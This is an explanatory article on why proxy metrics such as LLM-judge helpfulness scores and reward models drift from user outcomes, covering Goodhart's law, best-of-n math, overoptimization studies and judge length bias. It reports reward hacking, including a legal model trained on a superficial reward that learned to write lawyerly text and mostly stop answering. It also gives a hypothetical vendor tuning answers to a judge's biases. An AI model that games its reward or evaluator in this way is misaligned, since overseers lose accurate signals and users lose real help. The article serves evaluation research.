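# Proxy metrics and user outcomes in the evaluation of language models

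## What is the difference between a proxy metric and a user outcome?

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure because the outcome they care about is slow, expensive or hard to measure. A user outcome is what happened to a person who used a system, such as whether their problem went away or whether the decision they made was correct. Teams that build products on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use proxy metrics to make most of their daily choices, such as which prompt to keep and which version to release. A good proxy makes these choices faster without making them worse. But sometimes the proxy improves while the outcome stays the same or gets worse, and a team that watches only the proxy will not notice.

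For example, a company that sells home internet routers might run a support assistant that searches the company's help pages and uses a language model to write answers from the results. The team tracks a helpfulness score, which is a second language model's rating of how helpful an answer looks, and recall@10, the share of the relevant help pages that appear among the first ten search results. Over several months both metrics rise, but so does the number of customers who write in again about the same problem. One of them had asked how to get back online after a software update. The answer was clear and polite and included a link, but the linked page described an older router. The page for the right model was also among the ten search results, so this failed conversation scored well on both metrics.

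In 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that an AI voice bot would replace 45 customer service jobs. The bank said the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week. It later conceded that calls had risen and that team leaders were answering phones, according to the Augusta-Margaret River Times' *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, which drew on the Australian Financial Review. The bank reversed the decision and called it an error, as Information Age reported in *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. Neither report establishes that the bot caused the extra calls. The number of calls is also a proxy, since it can fall when customers give up on getting help.

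### The parts of the assistant

Engineers call the assistant's design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG: a system finds documents and a language model answers from them. The part that does the finding is the retriever, and recall@k is a common way to grade it. For one question, let R be the set of relevant documents in the collection and T_k the first k results. Then

$$\text{recall@}k = \frac{|R \cap T_k|}{|R|}$$

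Suppose four help pages are relevant to a question, and the retriever returns a list of ten documents with three of those pages in positions 2, 5 and 9. Recall@10 is 3/4, recall@5 is 2/4 and recall@1 is 0. The seven irrelevant documents do not lower recall@10, and moving the page in position 9 to position 1 would not raise it. Teams usually report average recall over many test questions.

The helpfulness score in the scenario comes from an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two. Older automatic metrics compared a machine's text with a reference text by a human writer. In *NLG Evaluation*, a review of how researchers have evaluated text generation since 1990, Reiter (2026) points out that this comparison makes little sense once the machine may write better than the human. LLM judges don't need a reference text, which helps explain why their use has spread.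 Reiter writes that they seem to work well in some cases and badly in others, and that many researchers use them without checking whether they work in the case at hand.

A reward model also produces helpfulness scores, but its main use is in training. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Engineers train the reward model on those choices to predict, with a score, how much people would like a new answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an algorithm then adjusts a language model to raise its answers' scores. A team that picks the best of five prompts by a judge's score is optimizing for that score only mildly. RLHF optimizes much more strongly, because every training step moves the model toward whatever the reward model scores highly, whether or not that helps anyone.

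### Three levels of measurement

A component metric, such as recall@10 for the retriever, measures one part of a system. A system-level check inspects the whole system's final output, including its citations and actions. Only a user-level check measures what happened to the user.

| Level | What the team examines | Measures for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Component metric | One part of the system | Recall@10 for the retriever; agreement between a reward model and human choices |
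| System-level check | The finished answer, with its citations and actions | Helpfulness score; citation correctness; citation faithfulness |
| User-level check | The customer afterwards | Follow-up on whether the router works; repeat contacts about the same problem |

Citation correctness means that the cited document supports the statement. Citation faithfulness means that the model drew the statement from that document. If a model writes a statement from memory and then cites a page that happens to agree, the citation is correct but not faithful.

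Some familiar measures are harder to classify. A thumbs-up comes from the customer, but usually before they have tried the fix, so it belongs with the helpfulness scores. The resolution rate is the share of support conversations that a company counts as solved, and companies define "solved" differently. If a company counts silence as solved, nobody has checked on the customer. Repeat contacts miss the people who give up, as mentioned earlier. A user-level check can therefore still be a proxy, though it is closer to the outcome than checks at the other two levels. Business figures can be proxies too. Reiter defines impact evaluation as measuring how real-world use of a system changes key performance indicators, but an indicator such as cost per conversation can improve while customers fare worse.

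Most published evaluations stop before the user level. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of AI capability can capture first-order effects, such as whether an output is accurate or toxic, but are systematically limited in measuring what happens once people use a system in a clinic or a bank. *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact* (Reiter, 2025) surveys the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language technology, and finds that perhaps 0.1% of the papers evaluate real-world impact, mostly in a sketchy way. Work on how people use AI does somewhat better. *SPHERE* (2025) presents a scheme for describing evaluations of human-AI systems and applies it to published papers. Of those from human-computer interaction, 20 of 21 looked beyond the model's output to its effect in use, compared with 10 of 18 from language processing. But only two papers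 in the whole set released a system into the real world and studied what users did with it.

The gap matters because nobody can detect a failing proxy from the proxy alone. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, uses the term proxy-target divergence for cases where a proxy improves while an independently measured target stagnates, worsens or remains uncertain. Including uncertain targets makes the definition broad, since a team with an uncertain target does not yet know whether it has a divergence. According to the survey, detecting divergence requires measuring both the proxy and the target, and the target measurement must not be a mere transformation of the proxy. For the router company, a second LLM judge with similar tendencies would be a poor check on the first. Phoning a sample of customers would be a better check, and would also give the metric's false-pass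 rate, the share of failed cases that it counts as successes.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, as researchers now use it, holds that a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once people or algorithms select for it. The law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they began to use the quantity of money to guide policy. Economists can count money in several ways, and each country chose the measure that had so far kept the most stable relationship with incomes and prices. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recalls that the economists Charles Goodhart and Andrew Crockett had found quite a stable relationship for Britain in 1970. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down.

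In an account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that governments had chosen as targets, though he grants that oil shocks and a property boom and bust would have disturbed the figures anyway. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that any pattern seen in past statistics tends to give way "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a humorous aside and says it rested on limited observation, not deeper analysis. Chance may also explain some of the breakdowns, because a relationship chosen as the most stable of several will have been stable partly by luck.

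The version most people quote is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry, traces it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about examination results. Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997) deals with the audit of British universities and observes that the auditors examined the provision institutions made for education more than the education of the students. System-level and user-level checks differ in the same way. Strathern's sentence is also stronger than Goodhart's, which described a tendency, because hers leaves no room for a target that still works tolerably well.

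Donald Campbell, a social scientist, made a related point about public statistics, arguably before Goodhart did. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to specific test items. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) distinguishes Campbell's concern, that participants exploit a metric, from Goodhart's, that an inference about a system fails once the system's rules change. Both problems can arise with language models. Reiter (2025) applies the law to his own field, where researchers may raise a system's score on a test set without making the system more useful.

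### Four ways for the link to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms. In its set-up, someone has a goal G that they cannot observe, so they act on a measure M, for example by keeping only the options whose M exceeds a cutoff.

The mildest mechanism, which they call regressional, needs nothing more than noise. If M equals G plus a random error, then the options with the highest M tend to have a high G and also a lucky error. Say the router company tries thirty prompts on the same test questions and keeps the prompt with the best helpfulness score. Part of the winner's lead is luck, and it will vanish on new questions. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no choice of measure avoids this unless the measure is exact. (The next section works out how large the loss is.)

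Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes a system into a region where nobody has checked the relationship between the proxy and the outcome. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above the speed it was designed for, so a rule that links its readings to storm damage fails in the worst storms. At the router company, answers that explained more had scored higher and solved more problems, but only within a range of two sentences to two paragraphs. After months of tuning, the assistant writes two pages. The scores keep rising, but customers with a dead connection don't read all the steps.

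In the causal variant, the team's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the outcome. The company's old logs showed that answers with numbered steps came from support staff who had understood the problem, and that customers who got such answers rarely wrote back. The staff's understanding had produced both the steps and the solved problems. When the team instructs the assistant to use numbered steps every time, the judge's scores go up, but the assistant understands the problem no better than before.

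Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant cite a supposed case from colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras. Suppose the router company buys its assistant from a vendor and renews the contract only if the helpfulness score stays above a threshold. The vendor finds out which judge the company uses and tunes the answers to that judge's biases, such as length bias, a tendency to score longer answers higher even when the extra text adds no value.

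These mechanisms often occur together, and several of them can produce the same symptom. Ulurmak and Kurban warn against naming a variant from the symptom alone. If scores and repeat contacts both rise, any of the four could be the cause. Scoring the chosen version again on fresh questions would expose a lead that was only luck, but it would not reveal that a vendor had studied the judge, because the judge would overrate the vendor's answers to those questions too.

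### Metrics that never worked and metrics that stopped working

All four variants of Goodhart's law apply to measures that were once linked to the goal. Many measures never were, though people often blame Goodhart's law for those too. Reiter's 2026 review lists this as an open problem of construct validity, since many evaluation techniques, especially benchmarks, do not measure what they are supposed to measure. Manheim says that people commonly choose such measures for convenience, although "easy to measure is rarely the same as important", and gives the example of the h-index, a score for scientists that its inventor recommended partly because anyone could compute it from an existing citation database. The router company could make the same mistake on its first day. If it labels a help page as relevant whenever the page mentions the word "update", a retriever can score well on recall@10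 by finding pages about the wrong router. The score would then be no guide to solved problems, even before the team began to tune the retriever.

In Manheim's other example, a measure stops working once students are graded on it. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, which may be true, and announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions they ask. Students then ask questions for the grade, including some that get in the way of learning. Campbell similarly held that school tests may be valuable indicators under normal teaching but lose that value when the scores become the goal of the teaching.

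A team needs outcome data from before it started selecting for a metric to tell whether the metric was never valid or optimization weakened its link to outcomes. If high-scoring answers solved no more user problems than low-scoring ones even then, the metric was never valid, and the team needs a different one because optimizing less will not fix it. If the link existed then but has since weakened, the metric may still be valid for answers that nobody tuned toward it, and the team can look for what the tuning changed. A good past record doesn't guarantee that a metric will keep tracking outcomes once a team optimizes for it. Central banks in the 1970s chose their targets because of such records, and the relationships still broke down.

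## Why does selecting for a metric weaken its link to the outcome?

Suppose the router company's assistant writes 16 answers to a question and sends the customer the one with the highest helpfulness score. Engineers call this best-of-n sampling, here with n = 16. It is a mild form of optimization because it doesn't retrain the model, and it is simple enough that we can calculate how much of the gain in the score is a real gain for the customer.

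### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose an answer's score is U = V + E, where V is the outcome, meaning how much the answer helps the customer, and E is an error independent of V. Suppose also that V and E each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. U then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so the highest-scoring of 16 independent answers has an expected score of 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50.

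V and E have the same distribution and contribute to U in the same way, so on average each makes up half of any score. The winning answer has an expected V of about 1.25. A random answer has an expected V of 0, so the selection helped customers, but only half of the apparent gain is real. If the team could select on V directly, the winning answer's expected V would be 1.77.

The real share depends on how noisy the score is. For normal variables with mean zero,

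$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}\, u$$

If the error has a quarter of V's variance, 80% of the gain is real, but if it has four times V's variance, only 20% is. The same arithmetic applies to the team that tried thirty prompts and kept the best. With equal variances, the winner would have an expected score of 2.89 and an expected outcome of 1.44. Testing each prompt on more questions reduces the error that comes from the chance selection of questions, but not an error that recurs on every question, such as a judge's preference for bullet points.

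Selection also weakens the correlation between score and outcome. The correlation is 0.71 across all answers but about 0.34 among the 4% that score above 2.5, because their scores hardly differ while their errors still vary a lot. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that with normal variables this correlation tends to zero as the cutoff rises, even while the expected outcome keeps rising. They call this case benign. The team can no longer use the metric to tell its best answers apart, but selecting on it has not harmed anyone. The outcome can fall only if the assumption of independent normal noise fails.

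### Rewarding a feature that becomes harmful

Now suppose the score rewards length as well as quality. Let Q be an answer's quality and L its length. These are independent standard normal variables, and L = 0 is the typical length. The score is U = Q + L. Customers also benefit from some extra detail, but very long answers make the step they need hard to find, so the outcome is V = Q + L − L².

Since V = U − L², the only unknown is the average of L² at a given score. Q and L contribute equally to U, so among answers with score u, L is normal with mean u/2 and variance 1/2. The average of a square is the squared mean plus the variance, which gives

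$$E[V \mid U = u] = u - \frac{u^2}{4} - \frac{1}{2}$$

This expected outcome rises until u = 2, where it reaches 0.5, and then falls.

Each extra point of score brings, on average, half a point of quality and half a point of length. The benefit of added quality is constant, but the harm from length grows with its square, so added length does little harm at first and much more later. At u = 2, the average answer has L = 1, and the harm from a little more length exactly cancels the benefit of a little more quality. Beyond that point, answers get worse for the customer even though their quality keeps improving. At scores above about 4.4, they are worse on average than an answer picked at random, which has an expected V of −1.

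Best-of-n sampling moves along this curve as n grows:

| Number of answers (n) | Expected score of the winner | Expected outcome, noise only | Expected outcome, with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | −0.19 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.23 |

With length in the score, the best choice is ten answers, and a thousand answers give a worse result than no selection at all. The scores, though, have the same distribution in both models, so the team would see the same numbers on its dashboard. Even a validation study might not help. Across ordinary answers the correlation between score and outcome is 0.71 in both models. To tell them apart, the team would need outcomes for its top-scoring answers. (How strongly real judges favour length is the subject of the next section.)

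### Over-optimization of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a rise and fall of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They wanted to know how the true quality of answers changes as one optimizes harder against a reward model, but collecting enough human ratings was too expensive. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

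To measure the amount of optimization they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the optimized model answers exactly as the original did and grows as the two drift apart. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for a thousand. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

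The constants α and β differ between the two methods. The best-of-n formula is a parabola, like the length example, and peaks at d = α/(2β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and then falls more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still held at n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher and fell more slowly.

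Gao and colleagues also conclude that independent normal noise cannot produce a peak, as the first calculation showed. They attribute the peak mostly to extremal failure. In their example, which resembles the router company's two-page answers, a reward model learns from ordinary answers that longer is better and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. They also report seeing optimized models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

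The main weakness of the study is that its "true" score came from another model. The study therefore shows how one proxy diverges from a better proxy, but nobody checked whether any answer helped a person. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not account for differences between the labels and what people want.

Later work also relies on a model for the true score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's preferences, and finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits training methods that have no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They find that from 600 to 300,000 training comparisons, the best achievable gold score grows very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number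 of comparisons. In their theory, the amount of optimization that a reward model can support, measured in KL divergence, grows only with the logarithm of its data. A team that optimizes harder without collecting many more comparisons will therefore start to optimize for the proxy's errors.

### Errors with heavy tails

The shape of the error's distribution matters as well as the error's size. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve, as with city populations and stock market returns. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a score U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is an error independent of V. If X has a heavy tail and V a sufficiently lighter one, the expected V among answers above a cutoff falls back to the overall average as the cutoff rises. This happens because an extremely high score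 is almost certainly the result of an extremely large error, so it reveals almost nothing about V. If X has a light enough tail and V has no upper limit, the expected V instead grows without limit.

In RLHF, engineers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model, measured by KL divergence. They hope this keeps the model's answers where the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues show that this isn't guaranteed when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. Suppose a model behaves as before, except that one answer in 10,000 gets a score of 10,000. The average score rises by about 1, but users see practically no difference. Whether the penalty prevents this depends on how rare such scores were in the original model. If the original model exceeded a score t with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail), the change adds about 0.002 units of KL divergence, compared with 1.8 for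 picking the best of 16 answers. For the same rise in the average score, a higher t makes the divergence even smaller. Under a bell curve, such scores would be so improbable in the original model that the divergence would grow with t.

This theorem proves that bad low-penalty models exist, but not that training will find them. When the error has a light tail and is independent of the outcome, the expected V of the best model under the penalty keeps rising as engineers relax the penalty. The penalty can also merely limit how far optimization goes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model, though they warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

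Other safeguards may do better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making rare answers common, keeps the score from inflating without limit for a broad class of heavy tails. Best-of-n sampling already has some protection because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as before. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unusual answers before picking the best of n, and reports that the true score keeps improving, whereas with ordinary best-of-n sampling it rises and then falls. However, limiting how much a score inflates does not guarantee a better outcome.

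Kwa and colleagues examined whether two open reward models have heavy-tailed errors. They could not observe the errors directly, so they looked at the scores, which were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extremely high scores and found only small gains. Light-tailed errors that are independent of the outcome should not produce the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, so Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on the outcome. In one of their examples, the score is exact for very good and very bad answers but has large random errors for middling ones. The errors average out to zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores all go to middling answers, because only those can get a large positive error.

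*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a score's errors are largest for bad answers, best-of-n sampling can do worse than picking an answer at random, even if the errors are bell-shaped. In one simulation where selection failed, the score still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, which would have looked respectable in an ordinary test.

### The legal model that stopped answering

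The experiments so far gradually increased optimization against reward models trained to be good proxies. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) optimized a model heavily against a deliberately superficial proxy. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on yes-or-no questions from 16 legal reasoning tasks. The proxy reward was based on counts of citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the answer was right. A separate "true" reward, not used in training, gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

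The model had learned to write longer, more lawyerly text and, usually, to give no answer. The instructions required a last line reading "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". On 320 fresh questions, the share of responses with such a line fell from 90% to 11%, and accuracy fell from 50% (chance) to 7%. Average length rose from 107 words to 193. When the trained model answered, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, but the 66% is based on only about 35 answers.

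The limit on response length may be part of the cause. Responses could not exceed 256 tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes, but the proxy kept rewarding length past that point. The model wrote up to the limit, so an answer placed at the end would have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot yet separate this effect from a learned habit of not committing to an answer, and a test with a higher limit would distinguish the two. They also trained only one model, with one random seed.

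The average true reward on the 320 questions moved only from about +0.10 before training to about +0.04 afterwards, even though the answers changed greatly. Before training, the right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out. Afterwards there were hardly any answers to count, which a client who needed a yes or no would have noticed at once. Sahoo and Shenk had also logged a score of how lawyerly the text looked, as a warning signal. The score depended mostly on length, so it rose to near its maximum and could no longer distinguish one text from another.

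This case is weaker evidence that optimization spoils a good metric than it may seem, because the lawyerliness score probably never tracked correctness on these questions. Even before training, responses with a higher score were slightly less likely to be correct, at least in a sample of 84. Accuracy was already falling at the early checkpoints, from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, with no initial rise. The experiment does show how much damage strong optimization can do with such a proxy, since merely reading the untrained model's scores would have done a team little harm.

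### When mild selection is harmless

Many practitioners would say that they select only mildly, by comparing a handful of prompts and keeping the one with the best score, and that this usually improves the product. Mathematics often supports this claim, but only under certain conditions.

For a choice between two answers, the condition is simple. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider questions with answers that are either right or wrong. Picking the higher-scoring of two answers beats picking at random exactly when a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time. With more candidates, the contest is between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring incorrect one, and the spread of the scores begins to matter more than their averages. Suppose both sets of scores are normal.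 If the mean is higher by a for correct answers, but the standard deviation is larger by b for wrong ones, then wrong answers catch up at roughly

$$n^{*} = e^{a^2/(2b^2)}$$

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, n* is around 270,000, far more samples than anyone would draw in practice. If their standard deviation is 1.5, n* is about 7. The formula is only a rough guide to where selection starts to favor wrong answers, but it shows that a modest difference in spread can determine whether best-of-16 is safe.

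Gui and colleagues give a more general condition, in which the effect of picking the best of n depends almost entirely on how the metric relates to outcomes in roughly the top 1/n of its scores. Best-of-4 is safe if higher scores still mean better outcomes in the top quarter, even if they don't in the top thousandth. For bounded outcomes and independent errors, they find that more selection never hurts if the errors are normal. The benefit levels off if the errors have exponential tails, and eventually disappears if they have heavy tails. More selection makes outcomes worse only if higher scores go with worse outcomes somewhere in the score range. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. Gui and colleagues' result allows several changes if the relationship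 between score and outcome also changes direction several times.

One of the patterns that Khalaf and colleagues list is immediate decline, in which any selection makes outcomes worse. Gui and colleagues found cases of it among 65 combinations of a reward model and a task with checkable answers. They selected from n responses, with n up to 32. In 59 combinations, the answers scoring in the top eighth were better than average. The six exceptions were all in code generation. One of those reward models was best at n = 2 and then got worse, and three others did harm as soon as n exceeded 1. Mild selection was therefore harmless in most of these cases, but a team could not have assumed that it would be, and the results don't cover larger n or outcomes that no program can check.

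Weak selection also adds up when it is repeated. In the length example, suppose the team tries five small variations of its assistant each week, keeps the highest-scoring one, and starts the next week from there. Suppose also that the variations differ in quality and length a tenth as much as the answers in the earlier calculation. Each week then adds about 0.08 to the expected length. The outcome improves for about 12 weeks, until L reaches 1, and then declines.

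## Do longer answers still get higher helpfulness scores?

The length example assumed a score that rewards length as much as quality. Early RLHF may have come close to that. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over the starting model. LLM judges also favored long answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Chiang and Lee in which models wrote long, needless calculations for questions that already contained the answers. GPT-4, acting as the judge, tended to prefer a long answer even when it was wrong and a short one was right.

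The bias still exists but now varies from model to model. In controlled tests, some judges score padded answers higher, while others are close to neutral. Several newer reward models have the opposite bias and mark down correct answers for being wordy.

### Length and information

A judge could prefer longer answers for a good reason, since they usually contain more information. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) studied the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer. They treated the quality a judge perceives as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimated with conditional entropy, a measure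 of how hard the text is to predict from the question.

In Hu and colleagues' main tests, GPT-4 wrote answers under various instructions and also judged them against its own ordinary answers, so a win rate of 50% means no change. Pasting the same answer three times added length but no information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also scored below 50%. But the win rate rose when the instructions asked for detailed answers and fell when they asked for concise ones. GPT-4 favoured text that looked informative over text that was merely long.

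Text can be informative without being useful, because entropy rises with any unpredictable content, whether or not readers need it. Hu and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 to give richly detailed, relevant and logical answers. This raised its win rate on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a common test set, from 50% to 70% without any change to the model. Nobody checked whether readers could do more with the new answers.

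### A correlation close to zero

The largest recent test suggests that length bias in judges has nearly gone. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, the newest released in March 2026. They used three standard collections of answer pairs but tested length bias on only one, MT-Bench, which has labels for which answer people preferred. They showed each judge the pairs in both orders, and the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias no longer needs to be a main focus of validation, though they tested only one set of judging instructions and do not claim that the bias is gone elsewhere.

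The way Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation might hide a bias toward longer answers. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer and sees a 300-word answer A and a 100-word answer B in both orders. It picks the first answer when A comes first and the second when B comes first. If the analysis records these verdicts as "first" and "second" but always takes the length difference as A minus B, the same difference of +200 words is paired once with each verdict, and the two cancel. Over the whole test set, the correlation would be zero even though the judge always picks the longer answer. The calculation works only if the verdict and the length difference refer to the same answer in both orders, and Norman and colleagues do not state how they matched them.

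The results give some reason to suspect a mistake, though they don't prove one. With 2,391 pairs, an unbiased judge's correlation would vary by about 0.02 either way through chance, yet all 21 correlations are within about 0.01 of zero. This is less surprising than it would be in 21 separate experiments, because the judges saw the same pairs and their chance errors would be partly correlated. But an accurate judge should also show a positive correlation if longer answers on MT-Bench are even slightly better on average. Norman and colleagues plan to release the individual verdicts, which would let anyone repeat the calculation.

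Norman and colleagues' other main finding is that the judges matched the human preference in 79% to 85% of MT-Bench pairs, but with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.38 to 0.51. Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. But 85% agreement would then give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, so something else must contribute.

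Ties are the likely explanation. The percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie, whereas the kappa values seem to include them. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) included ties in both the percentage and the kappa for a sample of 400 MT-Bench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 66% of them, compared with 83% in Norman and colleagues' test, but its kappa was almost the same (0.455 compared with 0.447).

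A judge that agrees closely with people may still have a length bias, since people may share it. Close agreement also doesn't show that the judge can recognize a correct answer. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B was fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels depend on correctness.

### Adding filler on purpose

A more direct test changes an answer's length while keeping its content the same. Soumik took short answers to 50 questions and had a language model expand them without adding facts. The short versions averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. Soumik's bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. All five of his judges also appear in Norman and colleagues' study:

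| Judge | Net preference for the longer answer (Soumik) | Length correlation on MT-Bench (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The three judges that clearly favoured filler have the lowest correlations of the five. The two measures could differ if a judge uses length mainly to break ties, which would matter less in MT-Bench, where most pairs differ in quality. Still, a net preference as strong as Llama's should be detectable in more than two thousand pairs. Soumik's small experiment is better evidence of whether judges reward filler than the much larger one.

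Fifty pairs are too few to show much about Claude, though. A score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs. An experimenter would need about 550 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference of that size, assuming no ties. Claude's score also changed sign with the judging prompt. It rose to +0.06 when Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to +0.14 when Soumik added a scoring rubric and combined the verdicts from both orders. GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and +0.28 with the same changes. A team therefore needs to test its judge with the prompt it uses. Soumik ran these experiments between April and June 2025, so they don't cover the newest models.

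Norman and colleagues' calculation may confuse position with length, which is an easy mistake to make. An earlier version of Soumik's own analysis confused the two, although the longer answer came first in only 34 of the 50 pairs. A leftover sentence in his paper still reports a negative bias for every model, but the corrected scores are positive for three of the five.

A preference for formatting can also be mistaken for length bias, because longer answers often have more headings and bullet points. Soumik compared the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, which chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges preferred Markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time. An experiment on length should therefore give both answers the same formatting.

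### Reward models that penalize length

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, whose answers anyone can check. For each problem they used a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a wordy rewrite of the correct one (477 words). They then measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, which wordiness alone should not affect.

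| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is wordy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they had similar lengths. Its 83.7% in the other column comes from choosing the longer text. The model would therefore have seemed competent on a test set whose correct answers happened to be longer.

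The four newer reward models do worse when the correct solution is the wordy one, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues argue that such efforts can create the opposite bias. Part of the drop may be justified, because a fairly small language model wrote the wordy versions and may have introduced mistakes.

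A simple correlation between length and score would not have revealed this. On RewardBench 2, which has a broader set of prompts and answers, scores still rise with length for AllenAI-Llama-8B (rank correlation 0.37) and Skywork-Llama-8B (0.27). DeBERTa's correlation is 0.61. Longer answers in such a collection may be better, so a reward model can give them higher scores on average and still undervalue a correct answer that is wordier than it needs to be. A team that saw only the 0.37 might add a length penalty and make the model undervalue such answers even more.

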